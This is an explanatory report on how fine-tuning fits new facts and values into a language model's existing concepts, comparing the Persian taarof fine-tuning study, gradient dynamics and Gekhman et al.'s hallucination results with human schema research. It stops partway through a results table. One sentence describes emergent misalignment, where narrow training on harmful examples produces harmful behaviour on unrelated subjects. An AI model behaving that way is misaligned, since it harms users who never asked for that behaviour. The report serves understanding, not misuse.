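# Does fine-tuning fit new values and facts into a model's existing concepts, or distort them?

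## Fine-tuning, schemas and the question

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict an enormous body of existing text. Developers then often fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of texts, chosen to teach it things like recent facts, a profession's rules or a set of moral principles. By then the network already has concepts, and the new material may not match them. The network might still store the material accurately, or it might store a version distorted by something it learned earlier. Fine-tuning might also damage older knowledge. Psychologists have studied the same situation in people since the 1920s, and they call a person's organised prior knowledge a schema.

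Politeness is a small example. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models trained mostly on English text tend to default to Anglophone manners, which favour directness. Persian speakers practise taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people repeat offers after a refusal, decline gifts they intend to accept and deflect compliments. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time." An English speaker would probably thank the driver and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the ritual and insist on paying.

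*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 450 role-play scenarios of this kind. About 70% of the scenarios called for taarof, and no model gave the expected reply in more than 42% of those. The same models scored between 76% and 93% on the remaining scenarios, where taarof would be out of place. An automatic politeness classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the replies met Persian expectations. Eleven people with no Iranian background did about as well as the models (42.3%), while eleven native speakers scored 81.8%. Both the models and the outsiders had a working concept of politeness, but it did not fit situations like the taxi example.

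### Example answers, preferences and adapters

Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and training makes that answer more probable. In the taxi case, an example would pair the driver's offer with a reply that insists on paying.

Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), minimises

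$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the better answer and $y^-$ the worse one. The model being trained assigns the probabilities $\pi$, and a frozen copy from before training assigns $\pi_0$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The quantity falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. In the taxi case, the model therefore receives both the insistence on paying, marked as the better answer, and the warm thank-you, marked as the worse one. Reinforcement learning, a third kind of post-training, instead scores answers that the model produces.

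Gohari Sadr and colleagues tried the first two methods on Llama 3 8B. They trained on 345 scenarios and tested on the other 105. GPT-4 judged each reply against a written expectation, and its judgments agreed with those of human judges on 94% of a sample of 50.

| Llama 3 8B | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
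| After DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

The percentages are out of 78 test scenarios in the first column and 27 in the second, so the gap between the two methods in the second column is only two scenarios and may be due to chance. The gain from DPO in the first column is much too large to be explained that way.

Fine-tuning can adjust all of a network's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine its behaviour. Many experimenters save memory by training low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a large table of weights, $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, so the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number in $W$. The rank limits the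 number of independent directions in which the adapter can change that layer's output, but even a very small adapter can alter the model's answers on many subjects.

### What a gradient step changes

All these methods work through the same small operation, repeated many times. A program measures the loss, a number that is high when the model's prediction is far from the training example, and calculates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight. That set of responses is the gradient. The program then moves every trainable weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

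$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size. Nowhere does this procedure write "Iranians insist on paying" into a slot reserved for facts about Iran. It nudges numbers that the model also uses for hotel bills, thank-you letters and the capital of France.

How much one lesson disturbs another answer is therefore a question with a mathematical form, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, works it out. Take one training example, $u$, and some other prompt, $o$, that the model is not training on at that moment. To a first approximation, a single step on $u$ changes the log-probabilities of the model's answers to $o$ by

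$$\Delta(x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)$$

The term $\mathcal{G}$ is the prediction gap, the difference between the model's prediction for the training example and what the example contains. It shrinks to zero when the model already gives the right answer. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the two prompts are to the network, and it is large when the same weights influence both answers in the same way. $\mathcal{A}$ adjusts for the model's current prediction on $o$. A training example that the model predicts badly therefore has a large effect, mostly on prompts the network treats as similar, which may not be the ones a person would call similar. Ren and Danica Sutherland use the same analysis in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* to suggest why some hallucinations (false statements given as fact) grow stronger after fine-tuning.

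A gradient step directly changes only a model's weights. The activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while it processes a text, change as a result, and *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) derives how. The change in activations at one word depends partly on the training signal at other words, because they share weights. Someone who wants to revise a single concept by fine-tuning can't change it directly and has to hope that the training examples change the right weights.

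### Schemas and the child who calls a cat a dog

A schema describes what is usually true of a kind of thing or event. The standard example is a restaurant, where people expect to sit down, order, eat and pay, in that order. A listener who hears only that a man ordered food will assume that he paid. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson built such a "script" into a story-reading program, which drew the same inference. David Rumelhart later described schemas as structures with slots. A schema for houses has a slot for the number of bedrooms, and each new house supplies a value. A schema leaves out most of the details of each occasion. Bein (2025), in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, connects schemas to dimensionality reduction, the compression of experience into fewer features, which involves part of the prefrontal cortex.

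Jean Piaget, who brought the term into developmental psychology, described two ways in which a child deals with something new. Suppose a child's schema for dogs covers any furry animal with four legs. The child sees a cat and calls it a dog, fitting it into the schema and ignoring differences such as the meowing. Piaget called this assimilation. Later the child learns that furry four-legged animals that meow are cats and revises the schema to distinguish them from dogs, which Piaget called accommodation.

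In *The Schema Spectrum*, Samiei, Precup and Richards combine Piaget's assimilation and accommodation with Rumelhart's slots to describe three processes, ordered by how well the new information fits. Integration happens when the fit is high. The learner stores the information quickly and accurately in a schema that hardly changes, as when the child meets an unfamiliar breed of dog. Assimilation happens when the fit is medium, and is also quick but alters the information. Accommodation is required when the fit is low, and takes more time and effort because the learner has to change the schema or form a new one. Frederic Bartlett's experiments on how people retell unfamiliar stories are the classic evidence for this kind of assimilation in adults.

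### Do language models do the same?

Programmers wrote schemas into early AI programs slot by slot, but nobody writes them into language models. Samiei and colleagues argue that language models nevertheless show all three processes, and they explain this with Harmony Theory, an idea from the 1980s. In this theory, a schema is a pattern of activity that a network is likely to settle into. An input that matches such a pattern uses connections that are already strong, so almost nothing has to change. An input that partly matches can use the same connections, but on recall the network may activate something that wasn't in the original. When the mismatch is large, learning has to change many connections.

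Samiei and colleagues also match the three processes to the ways a model takes in new material. In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples or facts in its prompt without any change to its weights. They compare this to integration when the prompt agrees with what the model learned in pretraining. When the two conflict, the model may keep only the parts of the prompt that agree with its earlier knowledge, or invent something that agrees better, which they compare to assimilation. They compare fine-tuning to accommodation, because it changes the weights and can modify or overwrite the information stored in them.

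The proposal is appealing as a description but has problems as a theory. Samiei and colleagues themselves point out that a person who integrates a fact keeps it, whereas a model that reads a fact in a prompt has lost it by the next conversation. A more serious problem is that the proposal sorts cases both by method (prompt or fine-tuning) and by fit, and these criteria can conflict. Fine-tuning data may fit a model's concepts perfectly, partly, or hardly at all. If fit is what matters, fine-tuning should produce integration and assimilation too, and the account in terms of connections seems to allow that.

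The taarof results do not fit neatly into the sorting by method. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues put twelve worked examples in the prompt of Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning it, its accuracy where taarof was expected rose from 37.2% to 57.6%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 59.0%, about one test scenario more than the examples did. Just writing the scenarios in Persian raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a much larger model, from 36.6% to 68.6%. Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that Llama had some latent knowledge of the culture that examples could activate. If so, fine-tuning partly activated a schema the model had already learned in pretraining, and "accommodation" would be the wrong name for that part of its effect. DPO raised accuracy considerably more, and some revision of the schema is more plausible there, though testing only the model's replies cannot establish it.

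This report tests the mapping on eight cases from language models. If fine-tuning is accommodation, a fine-tuned model should learn the new material accurately and revise its concepts to fit. If the model instead learns a version of the material distorted to fit an old concept, it would be assimilating during fine-tuning. The three processes might still be a useful description, but sorting them by method would fail.

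### Concepts in a network, and the values that depend on them

At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of several thousand activations that defines a point in a space with as many dimensions. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The more a text has to do with reckless speakers, for example, the further its activations lie along one particular direction. A simple way to find the direction is to average the activations over texts with the concept and subtract the average over texts without it. Some concepts, such as a city's position on a map, need at least two directions, which together span a subspace.

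The relations between such vectors can mirror relations between meanings. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen", but cautions that such a match does not guarantee that a model uses the concept as people do. Intervening on the model gives better evidence. If adding a concept's direction to the activations changes the model's answers in the way we would expect from the concept, the model is using that direction.

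A shared word is even weaker evidence. Rane and colleagues describe an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background of wolf photographs. They also describe an adult and a young child dividing juice between a short wide glass and a tall thin one. The child doesn't yet have the concept of volume and thinks the taller glass holds more. Both may want fair shares, but they will still disagree about how to pour the juice, because "fair" refers to amounts and they understand amounts differently.

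Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, turn this dependence into a formal argument. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery lies in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, and she does not know that the building is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she understands the layout will infer, wrongly, that she likes fast food better. The study compares an observer who models only her preferences with one who also models her understanding of the map, and bounds the difference in how well the resulting behaviour serves her:

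$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot \max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde{T}(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

$T$ describes how the world responds to each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and $\tilde{T}$ describes how Alice thinks it responds. $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The fraction multiplies the conceptual mismatch by 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and by 9,900 when it is 0.99. The bound only limits how large the error can get, but in simulated mazes built on Alice's problem, the observer who ignored her understanding did confidently infer the wrong preference, while the observer who accounted for it inferred the right one.

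A model trained on example answers is in a similar position to Alice's observer, who infers values from behaviour. Replies that decline an offer are consistent with "refuse everything", with "refuse at first when in Iran" and with rules that have nothing to do with taarof. Gohari Sadr and colleagues found models using a rule unrelated to taarof even before any fine-tuning. When GPT-4o was asked to imagine a woman offering to pay at a restaurant in Iran, it insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but explained that men customarily cover the meal. The norm applies whatever the sex of the two friends. The right behaviour is unreliable when it rests on the wrong concept. GPT-4o met expectations in 43.6% of scenarios when the other speaker was a woman and in 30.9% of matched scenarios when the speaker was a man.

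### Four questions for every case

The evidence that a model stored a lesson accurately is its performance on new wordings and new situations to which the lesson applies, since a model can repeat its training sentences without having learned much else. For this reason, Gohari Sadr and colleagues kept all variants of a scenario together in either the training set or the test set. Llama reached 79.5% after DPO, close to the native speakers' 81.8%, although the speakers answered a different selection of scenarios.

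*Was it altered to fit an old concept?* The direction of the errors matters more here than their number. A model that has assimilated a rule makes mistakes that lean towards something it knew before, like the child who calls a cat a dog, while a model that has learned the rule badly makes scattered mistakes. Correct answers are also worth checking, because the stated reason may reveal the old concept. After DPO, Llama correctly refused to let a friend buy the popcorn at a cinema in Iran, but added "You're a guest in our home". The phrase doesn't fit a cinema, and it suggests a stock formula for hospitality at least as much as an understanding of who pays for what. Measuring activations can add evidence by showing whether the new material lies along a direction the model already had.

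To find out whether fine-tuning damaged old knowledge, an experimenter tests the model before and after on material it had already learned and that the training data did not contradict. It helps to compare the result with a model that received the same amount of training on unrelated text, because any training changes the weights and some loss may have nothing to do with what the training data teaches. If a hint or a little retraining brings the lost answers back, the knowledge was probably still there and the model had stopped expressing it.

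To see whether a model has over-extended a lesson, we can test it on cases just outside the lesson's proper range, where the old response is still correct. In one taarof scenario, an employee offers the head of the company a traditional tea from the employee's own culture, and declining it could seem disrespectful. A model that had learned to refuse everything would fail there. Llama improved on such scenarios, from 17 right out of 27 to 21 after supervised fine-tuning and 19 after DPO, so it did not over-extend the lesson within Iranian settings. Gohari Sadr and colleagues left the effect on other cultures' norms to later work. Over-extension can reach much further, as in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects.

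One wrong answer can raise both of the last two questions. If the fine-tuned model insists on paying a Toronto taxi driver who has sincerely offered a free ride, it may have lost the Anglophone rule, or it may still have that rule but apply the Persian one too widely. Asking it directly what a Canadian passenger would normally say would help distinguish these possibilities.

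## What people do with stories and facts that do not fit

### Retelling "The War of the Ghosts"

Between 1913 and 1916 Frederic Bartlett asked students, colleagues and other residents of Cambridge to read a Native American folk tale. In the tale, two young men go to a river to hunt seals and meet some warriors in a canoe. One of the men joins the warriors, who attack a town upriver. During the fight he hears that he has been shot, but he feels nothing, and he thinks, "Oh, they are ghosts." He goes home and tells people about the battle. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

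According to Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, Bartlett wanted to see how educated English readers would deal with a story that had no obvious rational order to them. The participants read the story twice at their normal speed and wrote it down from memory about fifteen minutes later. They wrote it again after longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years.

The readers made the story more English. By the second retelling, over half of them had changed the canoes into boats. Seal hunting became fishing, and they soon garbled the place names Egulac and Kalama, then dropped them. The black thing became the man's dying breath or his soul. One reader could not see how a wounded man could feel nothing, until he decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan. Bartlett called such changes rationalisation and published the results in his 1932 book *Remembering*.

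These errors tend to reflect what the readers already knew, and a later experiment suggests that readers with different knowledge make different errors. In 2014 Wagoner and Alex Gillespie had pairs of people recall the story together. Several participants added that the young man had been a ghost himself, which none of Bartlett's readers had done. Wagoner and Gillespie suspect that the participants got the idea from films such as *The Sixth Sense*, whose hero discovers at the end that he is dead.

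Most of the important changes appeared in the first retelling, and later versions kept its outline. Kay, a psychologist, repeated the experiment in 1955 and read the original aloud again after every attempt so that people could hear their mistakes. Over six sessions, each person's versions still stayed very close to their first one, and hearing the correct text again did little to correct misunderstandings formed at the start.

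Bartlett published selected examples and almost no statistics, and critics doubted that his readers had misremembered anything. In 1967 Gauld and Stephenson told participants to write only what they were sure of, and found few errors. They concluded that Bartlett's readers had been inventing material to fill gaps. But they tested people straight after the story and counted only extreme departures, so changes like "canoes" to "boats" did not count. In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, Bergman and Roediger (1999) tested people after 15 minutes and after a week, then tested those they could still reach after six months. Strict instructions made a difference at the first test, but not a week later. People recalled less as time passed, and a growing share of what they recalled was badly distorted. At long delays they also added new statements.

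But people don't change every unfamiliar detail when they remember a story. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that psychologists, and sometimes Bartlett himself, drew too strong a conclusion from a story chosen because it was likely to change. One person who read the story still remembered two of its proper names ten years later. On Ost and Costall's reading of Bartlett's theory, people change a detail that doesn't fit a schema if they can make it fit, and a detail they can't make fit should persist more or less unchanged.

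### A round Earth with flat ground inside it

Bartlett's readers had no particular reason to believe the folk tale, but children who hear at school that the Earth is round are supposed to believe it. For *Mental Models of the Earth* (1992), Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer interviewed 60 American children, aged about six to eleven, to find out how they understood this. They asked what shape the Earth is, but a child can simply repeat the word "round". So they also asked questions whose answers the children were unlikely to have learned by heart, such as where you would end up if you walked for many days in a straight line, and whether you could reach an edge.

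Many children who said the Earth was round pictured something other than an ordinary globe. Some described a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it and the sky overhead. Others described two Earths, a round one up in the sky and a flat one under their feet. A few described a sphere flattened at the top and bottom, where people could stand.

| Model of the Earth | First grade | Third grade | Fifth grade |
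|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere with people all around it | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Flattened sphere | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Two Earths | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Flat disc or rectangle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No consistent model | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Vosniadou and Brewer trace the hybrids to two beliefs that children get from everyday life: the ground is flat, and things fall down unless something holds them up. These beliefs imply that people on the underside of a real sphere would fall off. The hollow sphere lets a child accept what the teacher says and keep both beliefs, which makes it a very clear example of assimilating a taught fact. The two-Earth model had disappeared by fifth grade, but six of the twenty fifth-graders still thought the Earth was hollow.

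Other psychologists dispute how many children really hold such models. Gavin Nobes and his colleagues had children choose among ready-made pictures and found more correct answers and fewer coherent hybrids, as if the children had scattered facts and no theory. When Nobes and Georgia Panagiotaki gave adults a drawing task and questions like the original ones, some adults also gave answers that would count as naive, apparently because the questions confused them. Vosniadou replied that recognising the right picture is easier than reasoning from it. Both sides have a point, and both points apply to testing language models. A multiple-choice question can miss an old concept that the model still uses when it reasons, and a confusing question can lead a model with the right concept to give a wrong answer.

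### Opinions that seem nearer or further than they are

People's attitudes can also make them exaggerate how far a message is from their own view. In the 1950s Oklahoma still prohibited the sale of most alcohol, and Carl Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Muzafer Sherif (1957) played its residents a talk that argued moderately for relaxing the law. Listeners then marked where they thought the speaker stood on a scale from strict prohibition to free sale. People whose views were close to the speaker's tended to place the talk even closer to their own position than it was. Committed prohibitionists thought the talk favoured alcohol more than it did, and committed opponents of prohibition thought it favoured prohibition more than it did.

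Sherif and Hovland built a theory on such results in their book *Social Judgment* (1961). In their theory, each person accepts a range of positions around their own and rejects a range further out. People judge a message in or near the acceptable range as closer to their own view than it is, which Sherif and Hovland also called assimilation. They judge a message in the rejected range as further away than it is, which is called contrast. People who care more strongly about an issue reject a wider range of positions. In an earlier experiment, Hovland and Sherif asked people to sort 114 statements about Black Americans into eleven piles, from least to most favourable. Black participants, and white participants who strongly supported Black Americans, put many fairly neutral statements in with the hostile ones.

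Contrast doesn't match any of Piaget's processes, because the person exaggerates how far the message is from their own view instead of storing it accurately or bending it towards that view. Later experiments also found contrast more reliably than this kind of assimilation. Some of both effects may come from how people use a rating scale. A prohibitionist who calls a mild talk "very wet" may have understood it correctly but apply that label to milder views than other people would.

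### Rats that already knew the layout

Prior knowledge can also help a learner store something accurately, and the clearest demonstration comes from rats. In *Schemas and memory consolidation*, Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007) trained rats in a square arena 1.6 metres wide. A rat first tasted one of six flavours of food, such as banana or bacon, in a start box. It could then dig up more of that food in the arena, where each flavour had its own sand well. The rats took about a month to learn which well went with each flavour.

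Then the experimenters closed two of the wells, opened two new ones nearby and put two new flavours in them. Each rat had one trial with each new pairing of flavour and well. A day later, in a test with no food in the wells, the rats dug in the right place.

More surprisingly, when the rats had a suitable schema, the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, took over storage of the new memories within two days. Rats and people normally depend on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to form memories of this kind, and the neocortex takes over gradually, over weeks or longer. Tse and colleagues destroyed the hippocampus in ten rats about 48 hours after the single trial. These rats still remembered the new pairs, though they could no longer learn any others. Another group, which lost the hippocampus only three hours after the trial, did not remember the new pairs.

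Rats can improve at a task by learning its general rules. In a later maze experiment, *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, rats improved from 18% to 56% correct in ten days, mainly by learning rules such as not going back to an arm they had already tried. Tse and colleagues had controlled for this kind of improvement. When they moved their experienced rats to a new room with new flavours and a new layout, the rats learned as slowly as they had the first time. They also trained nine rats in two rooms at once, keeping the flavours in the same places in one room and reshuffling them every two sessions in the other. The rats remembered a new flavour-place pair after one trial only in the room with the stable layout.

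Tse and colleagues say that the rats "assimilated" the new pairs, but in Samiei and colleagues' terms this is integration, because the rats stored the pairs accurately. Nothing the rats learned in that single trial contradicted the old map. For example, they never had to learn that the banana had moved.

### A wallet or a tomato in a handbag

People remember things that fit a schema, such as a wallet in a handbag, and may also remember things that clash with it, such as a tomato in a handbag. SLIMM, a model by Marlieke van Kesteren and colleagues, explains both with two brain systems. When an event matches the active schema, the medial prefrontal cortex helps the neocortex learn the matching details quickly. It also suppresses the hippocampus, so details irrelevant to the schema get lost. When an event strongly conflicts with the schema, it produces a prediction error, and the hippocampus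 stores the whole event, including incidental details such as the handbag's color. Events between these extremes get neither kind of help, so a graph of memory against fit should be U-shaped.

Greve, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Is Power*, tested this with schemas that people learned in the laboratory. Participants saw displays such as two umbrellas above three shoes and judged which group was worth more. One kind of object was worth twice as much as the other, and participants had to learn which from feedback. For some pairs of objects, the rule stayed the same. For others, it reversed on the last trial, after people had come to rely on it. For the rest, it kept changing, so people could hardly learn a rule. Afterwards, participants had to recognise the exact numbers of objects they had seen, which they could not work out from the rule.

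Across four experiments, people remembered displays better when they followed or broke an established rule than when there was no stable rule. The two advantages differed as SLIMM predicts. When displays followed the rule, people also remembered the first one better, though they had seen it before they could know the rule, so some of the benefit must have arisen later. People also remembered details unrelated to the rule when a display broke it.

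Other experiments have not found the U-shape. In one by van Kesteren's own group, people saw a classroom with chalk, a taxi rank with a pen or a tennis court with a soup ladle, and their memory was better the more the object fitted the scene. This may be because chalk reminds people of classrooms, which helps them find the right memory, while a soup ladle doesn't remind them of a tennis court. Yacoby, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory*, tried to limit this effect. Their 138 students saw scenes such as a tennis court with either a tennis ball or a bear on it, and rated how surprising each object was. When students had to recognise the objects, only the expected ones had an advantage. A U-shape did appear when they had to say whether an object had been expected or surprising, although SLIMM predicts an advantage only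 for surprising objects on that question. *Explaining away the impossible* cites two studies of sentences that did not find even the usual advantage for material that fits.

People can also score well on material that fits what they know partly because they accept anything plausible. *A double edged sword* found that people were better at recognising objects that suited a scene, but also more often claimed to have seen suitable objects that had not been there, especially in middle and old age. Brod and Shing (2019) describe the same increase in both true and false memories in older adults. An experimenter who tests only true statements cannot distinguish this readiness to accept plausible statements from good memory.

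The low point of the U in the experiment by Greve and colleagues came from a condition with little or no schema. It therefore doesn't directly show what happens with material that partly fits a strong schema, such as the idea of a round Earth for a child who knows that the ground is flat. The benefit of a good fit is fairly secure. A strong conflict also helps in some experiments, but this depends on the test and, if SLIMM is right, on having a hippocampus.

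### A fast store and a slow one

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed complementary learning systems theory to explain why a brain would need two places to store memories. The neocortex stores knowledge in connections that many memories share. If robins and canaries activate similar patterns, whatever someone learns about robins carries over to canaries, and also to a similar bird seen for the first time. But changing a connection for one memory changes it for all the others that share it, so the neocortex has to learn in small steps, averaging over many experiences. The hippocampus can learn from a single experience because it gives even similar events patterns that hardly overlap. Later, partly during sleep, it replays recent events to the neocortex, which learns them a little at a time, mixed with reminders of older ones.

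The theory grew partly out of a failure of artificial networks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other digits, then trained it only on adding two. It soon got most of the old sums wrong. They called this catastrophic interference.

McClelland and colleagues reproduced the problem in a network that had learned facts about eight plants and animals, including a robin, a canary and a salmon. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. When they trained the network on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to make errors about the animals it had already learned. When they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, the network learned more slowly, with little harm to its earlier learning.

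A much smaller example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a network predicts whether an animal flies by adding two weights, one shared by all birds and one for the species:

$$\text{flies}(x) = w_{\text{bird}} + w_x$$

A result of 1 means yes and 0 means no. The network has been trained only on flying birds, so $w_{\text{bird}}$ is 1 and every species weight is 0. It predicts 1 for the penguin, but the right answer is 0. The error doesn't identify which weight should change, so gradient descent lowers $w_{\text{bird}}$ and $w_{\text{penguin}}$ equally, to 0.5 and −0.5. The prediction for the penguin is now correct, but the predictions for the robin and for a wren that never appeared in training have dropped from 1 to 0.5.

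If each round of training also includes the robin, the network settles at $w_{\text{bird}} = 2/3$, $w_{\text{penguin}} = -2/3$ and $w_{\text{robin}} = 1/3$. The predictions for both trained birds are now correct, but the prediction for the wren is only 2/3. With eight flying birds in the mix, the shared weight and the prediction for the wren are both 0.9. Mixing works because the old examples raise the shared weight whenever the penguin lowers it, so the exception has to go into the penguin's own weight.

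If the new animal is an ordinary flying bird, the network already predicts 1, so there is no error on this question and nothing changes. McClelland made a similar point with the larger network in 2013. The rat experiments had challenged the theory because the neocortex took over a new pair in two days, which is hard to explain if it always learns slowly. He found that the network quickly learned new animals with the usual traits of their kind, such as a trout, and that they did little harm to what it knew, even when old items were not mixed in. The penguin still caused trouble. So how fast the slow store learns depends on what it already contains. In 2020 McClelland, McNaughton and Andrew Lampinen added that a network quickly learns the part of a new item that lies along dimensions it already uses, and learns the rest slowly. They also found that it may be enough to mix in only the old items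 that resemble the new one.

### What this predicts for a network with one slow store

A language model resembles the neocortical half of this theory because it has shared weights and learns in small steps. A prompt can hold a new fact for a while, somewhat as the hippocampus holds a recent event, but nothing replays the fact to the weights unless a developer trains the model on it.

Material that fits a model's existing concepts should therefore be easy to learn. A model already trained on many facts about finches should learn about a newly discovered finch in few training steps, accurately and with little damage to anything else it has learned. A test of accuracy should also include plausible false statements about the new finch, since the model may treat any plausible statement about it as true.

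Some children who are told the Earth is round picture a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside. We should expect something similar when fine-tuning material only partly fits a model's existing concepts. The model would repeat the taught sentence but still answer questions about its consequences from the old concept. More copies of the sentence may not help much if the model can lower its loss just by reproducing the words. Examples that spell out the consequences should help more, because the model would get them wrong if it relied on the old concept.

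Human and machine learning should differ most when new material strongly conflicts with old. People can sometimes store a surprising event separately, in the hippocampus, and remember it better because it was surprising. In fine-tuning, Ren's formula implies that a surprising example mostly causes a larger change to shared weights. That change can damage what the model knew about similar things, like the robin, and extend what it just learned to things absent from the fine-tuning data, like the wren. In the small example, a single change to the shared weight causes both effects, so interference and over-extension should often appear together. A large model has far more weights in which to store an exception, so the damage need not be as bad as in a network with one weight for all birds.

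Mixing old examples into the training data should reduce both problems. Examples close to the new material should work better than the same amount of unrelated text, because they counteract the changes that the new material makes to the weights.

Sherif and Hovland's results suggest, more tentatively, that a model fine-tuned on a norm close to one it already follows may just restate the old norm in new wording. A model fine-tuned on a distant norm might express a version more extreme than anything in the training texts. People exaggerate most when they care about an issue, and it isn't clear that anything in a model has the same effect as caring. But the prediction is easy to test by having independent judges place the training texts and the model's later answers on the same scale.

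## Training a model on facts it did not know

An isolated fact, such as which county a small town is in, seems easy for a language model to learn, because the model already has concepts of towns and counties and knows nothing that contradicts the answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when fine-tuning includes thousands of facts like this. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023 that is now several generations out of date. Other researchers have since found the same effect in newer models, and many of them grade a model's knowledge in the same way.

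### Four grades of knowledge

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short-answer questions built from the public database Wikidata. Each question is about one property of one person, place or thing. To find out which questions PaLM 2-S could already answer, Gekhman and colleagues asked it each one 170 times. They used ten prompts with different worked examples, because the examples can change a model's answer. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, and 16 sampled answers, in which it picks among the probable words partly at random.

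| Grade | Rule | Example (right answer) | The model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan, Punta Gorda | 23% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, sampled answer sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | Film director, actor, musician, journalist | 17% |
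| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. They checked 100 answers that failed to match, and 90 were wrong. The unknown grade also seems reliable, because the models they later fine-tuned on facts of a single grade never got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

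The researchers used real facts rather than invented ones because they wanted to study adding facts, not replacing them. Invented facts would certainly have been new to the model, but an invented birthplace for Barack Obama, for example, would contradict something it already knows.

### The cost of learning the unknown facts

Every training set contained 6,142 questions with the same mixture of topics, and only the share of unknown facts varied. Since more unknown facts meant fewer known ones, Gekhman and colleagues also trained on each set with the unknown facts removed. The test questions were about people, places and things other than those in the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it learned in pretraining.

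PaLM 2-S learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones. When training ended at that peak, which is called early stopping, test accuracy was almost the same as when the unknown facts had been left out.

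After 50 passes the model had learned every training example, and the unknown facts now seriously reduced its accuracy. The drop grew with their share of the training set. Fifty passes on only the known facts reduced accuracy very little, so the drop didn't come from long training alone. Ren's formula suggests that the known facts did less harm because the model already predicted their answers fairly well, so they soon stopped changing the weights.

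Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the results from all these training sets, measured after every pass:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown training examples the model has learned to answer so far. The formula explains 86% of the variation in test accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$).

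Suppose that half the training set is unknown. Once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, which is roughly its state at early stopping, the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well takes off 4.15 points and leaves 36.4%. The real model scored 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after full training. Both predictions are more than two points too low, but the predicted fall is almost exactly right. (Even the better scores look poor because a third of the test questions were unknown to the model from the start.)

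Training on one grade at a time shows where the losses fall. Each cell gives accuracy at early stopping and then after full training.

| Trained only on | All test questions | Highly known test questions |
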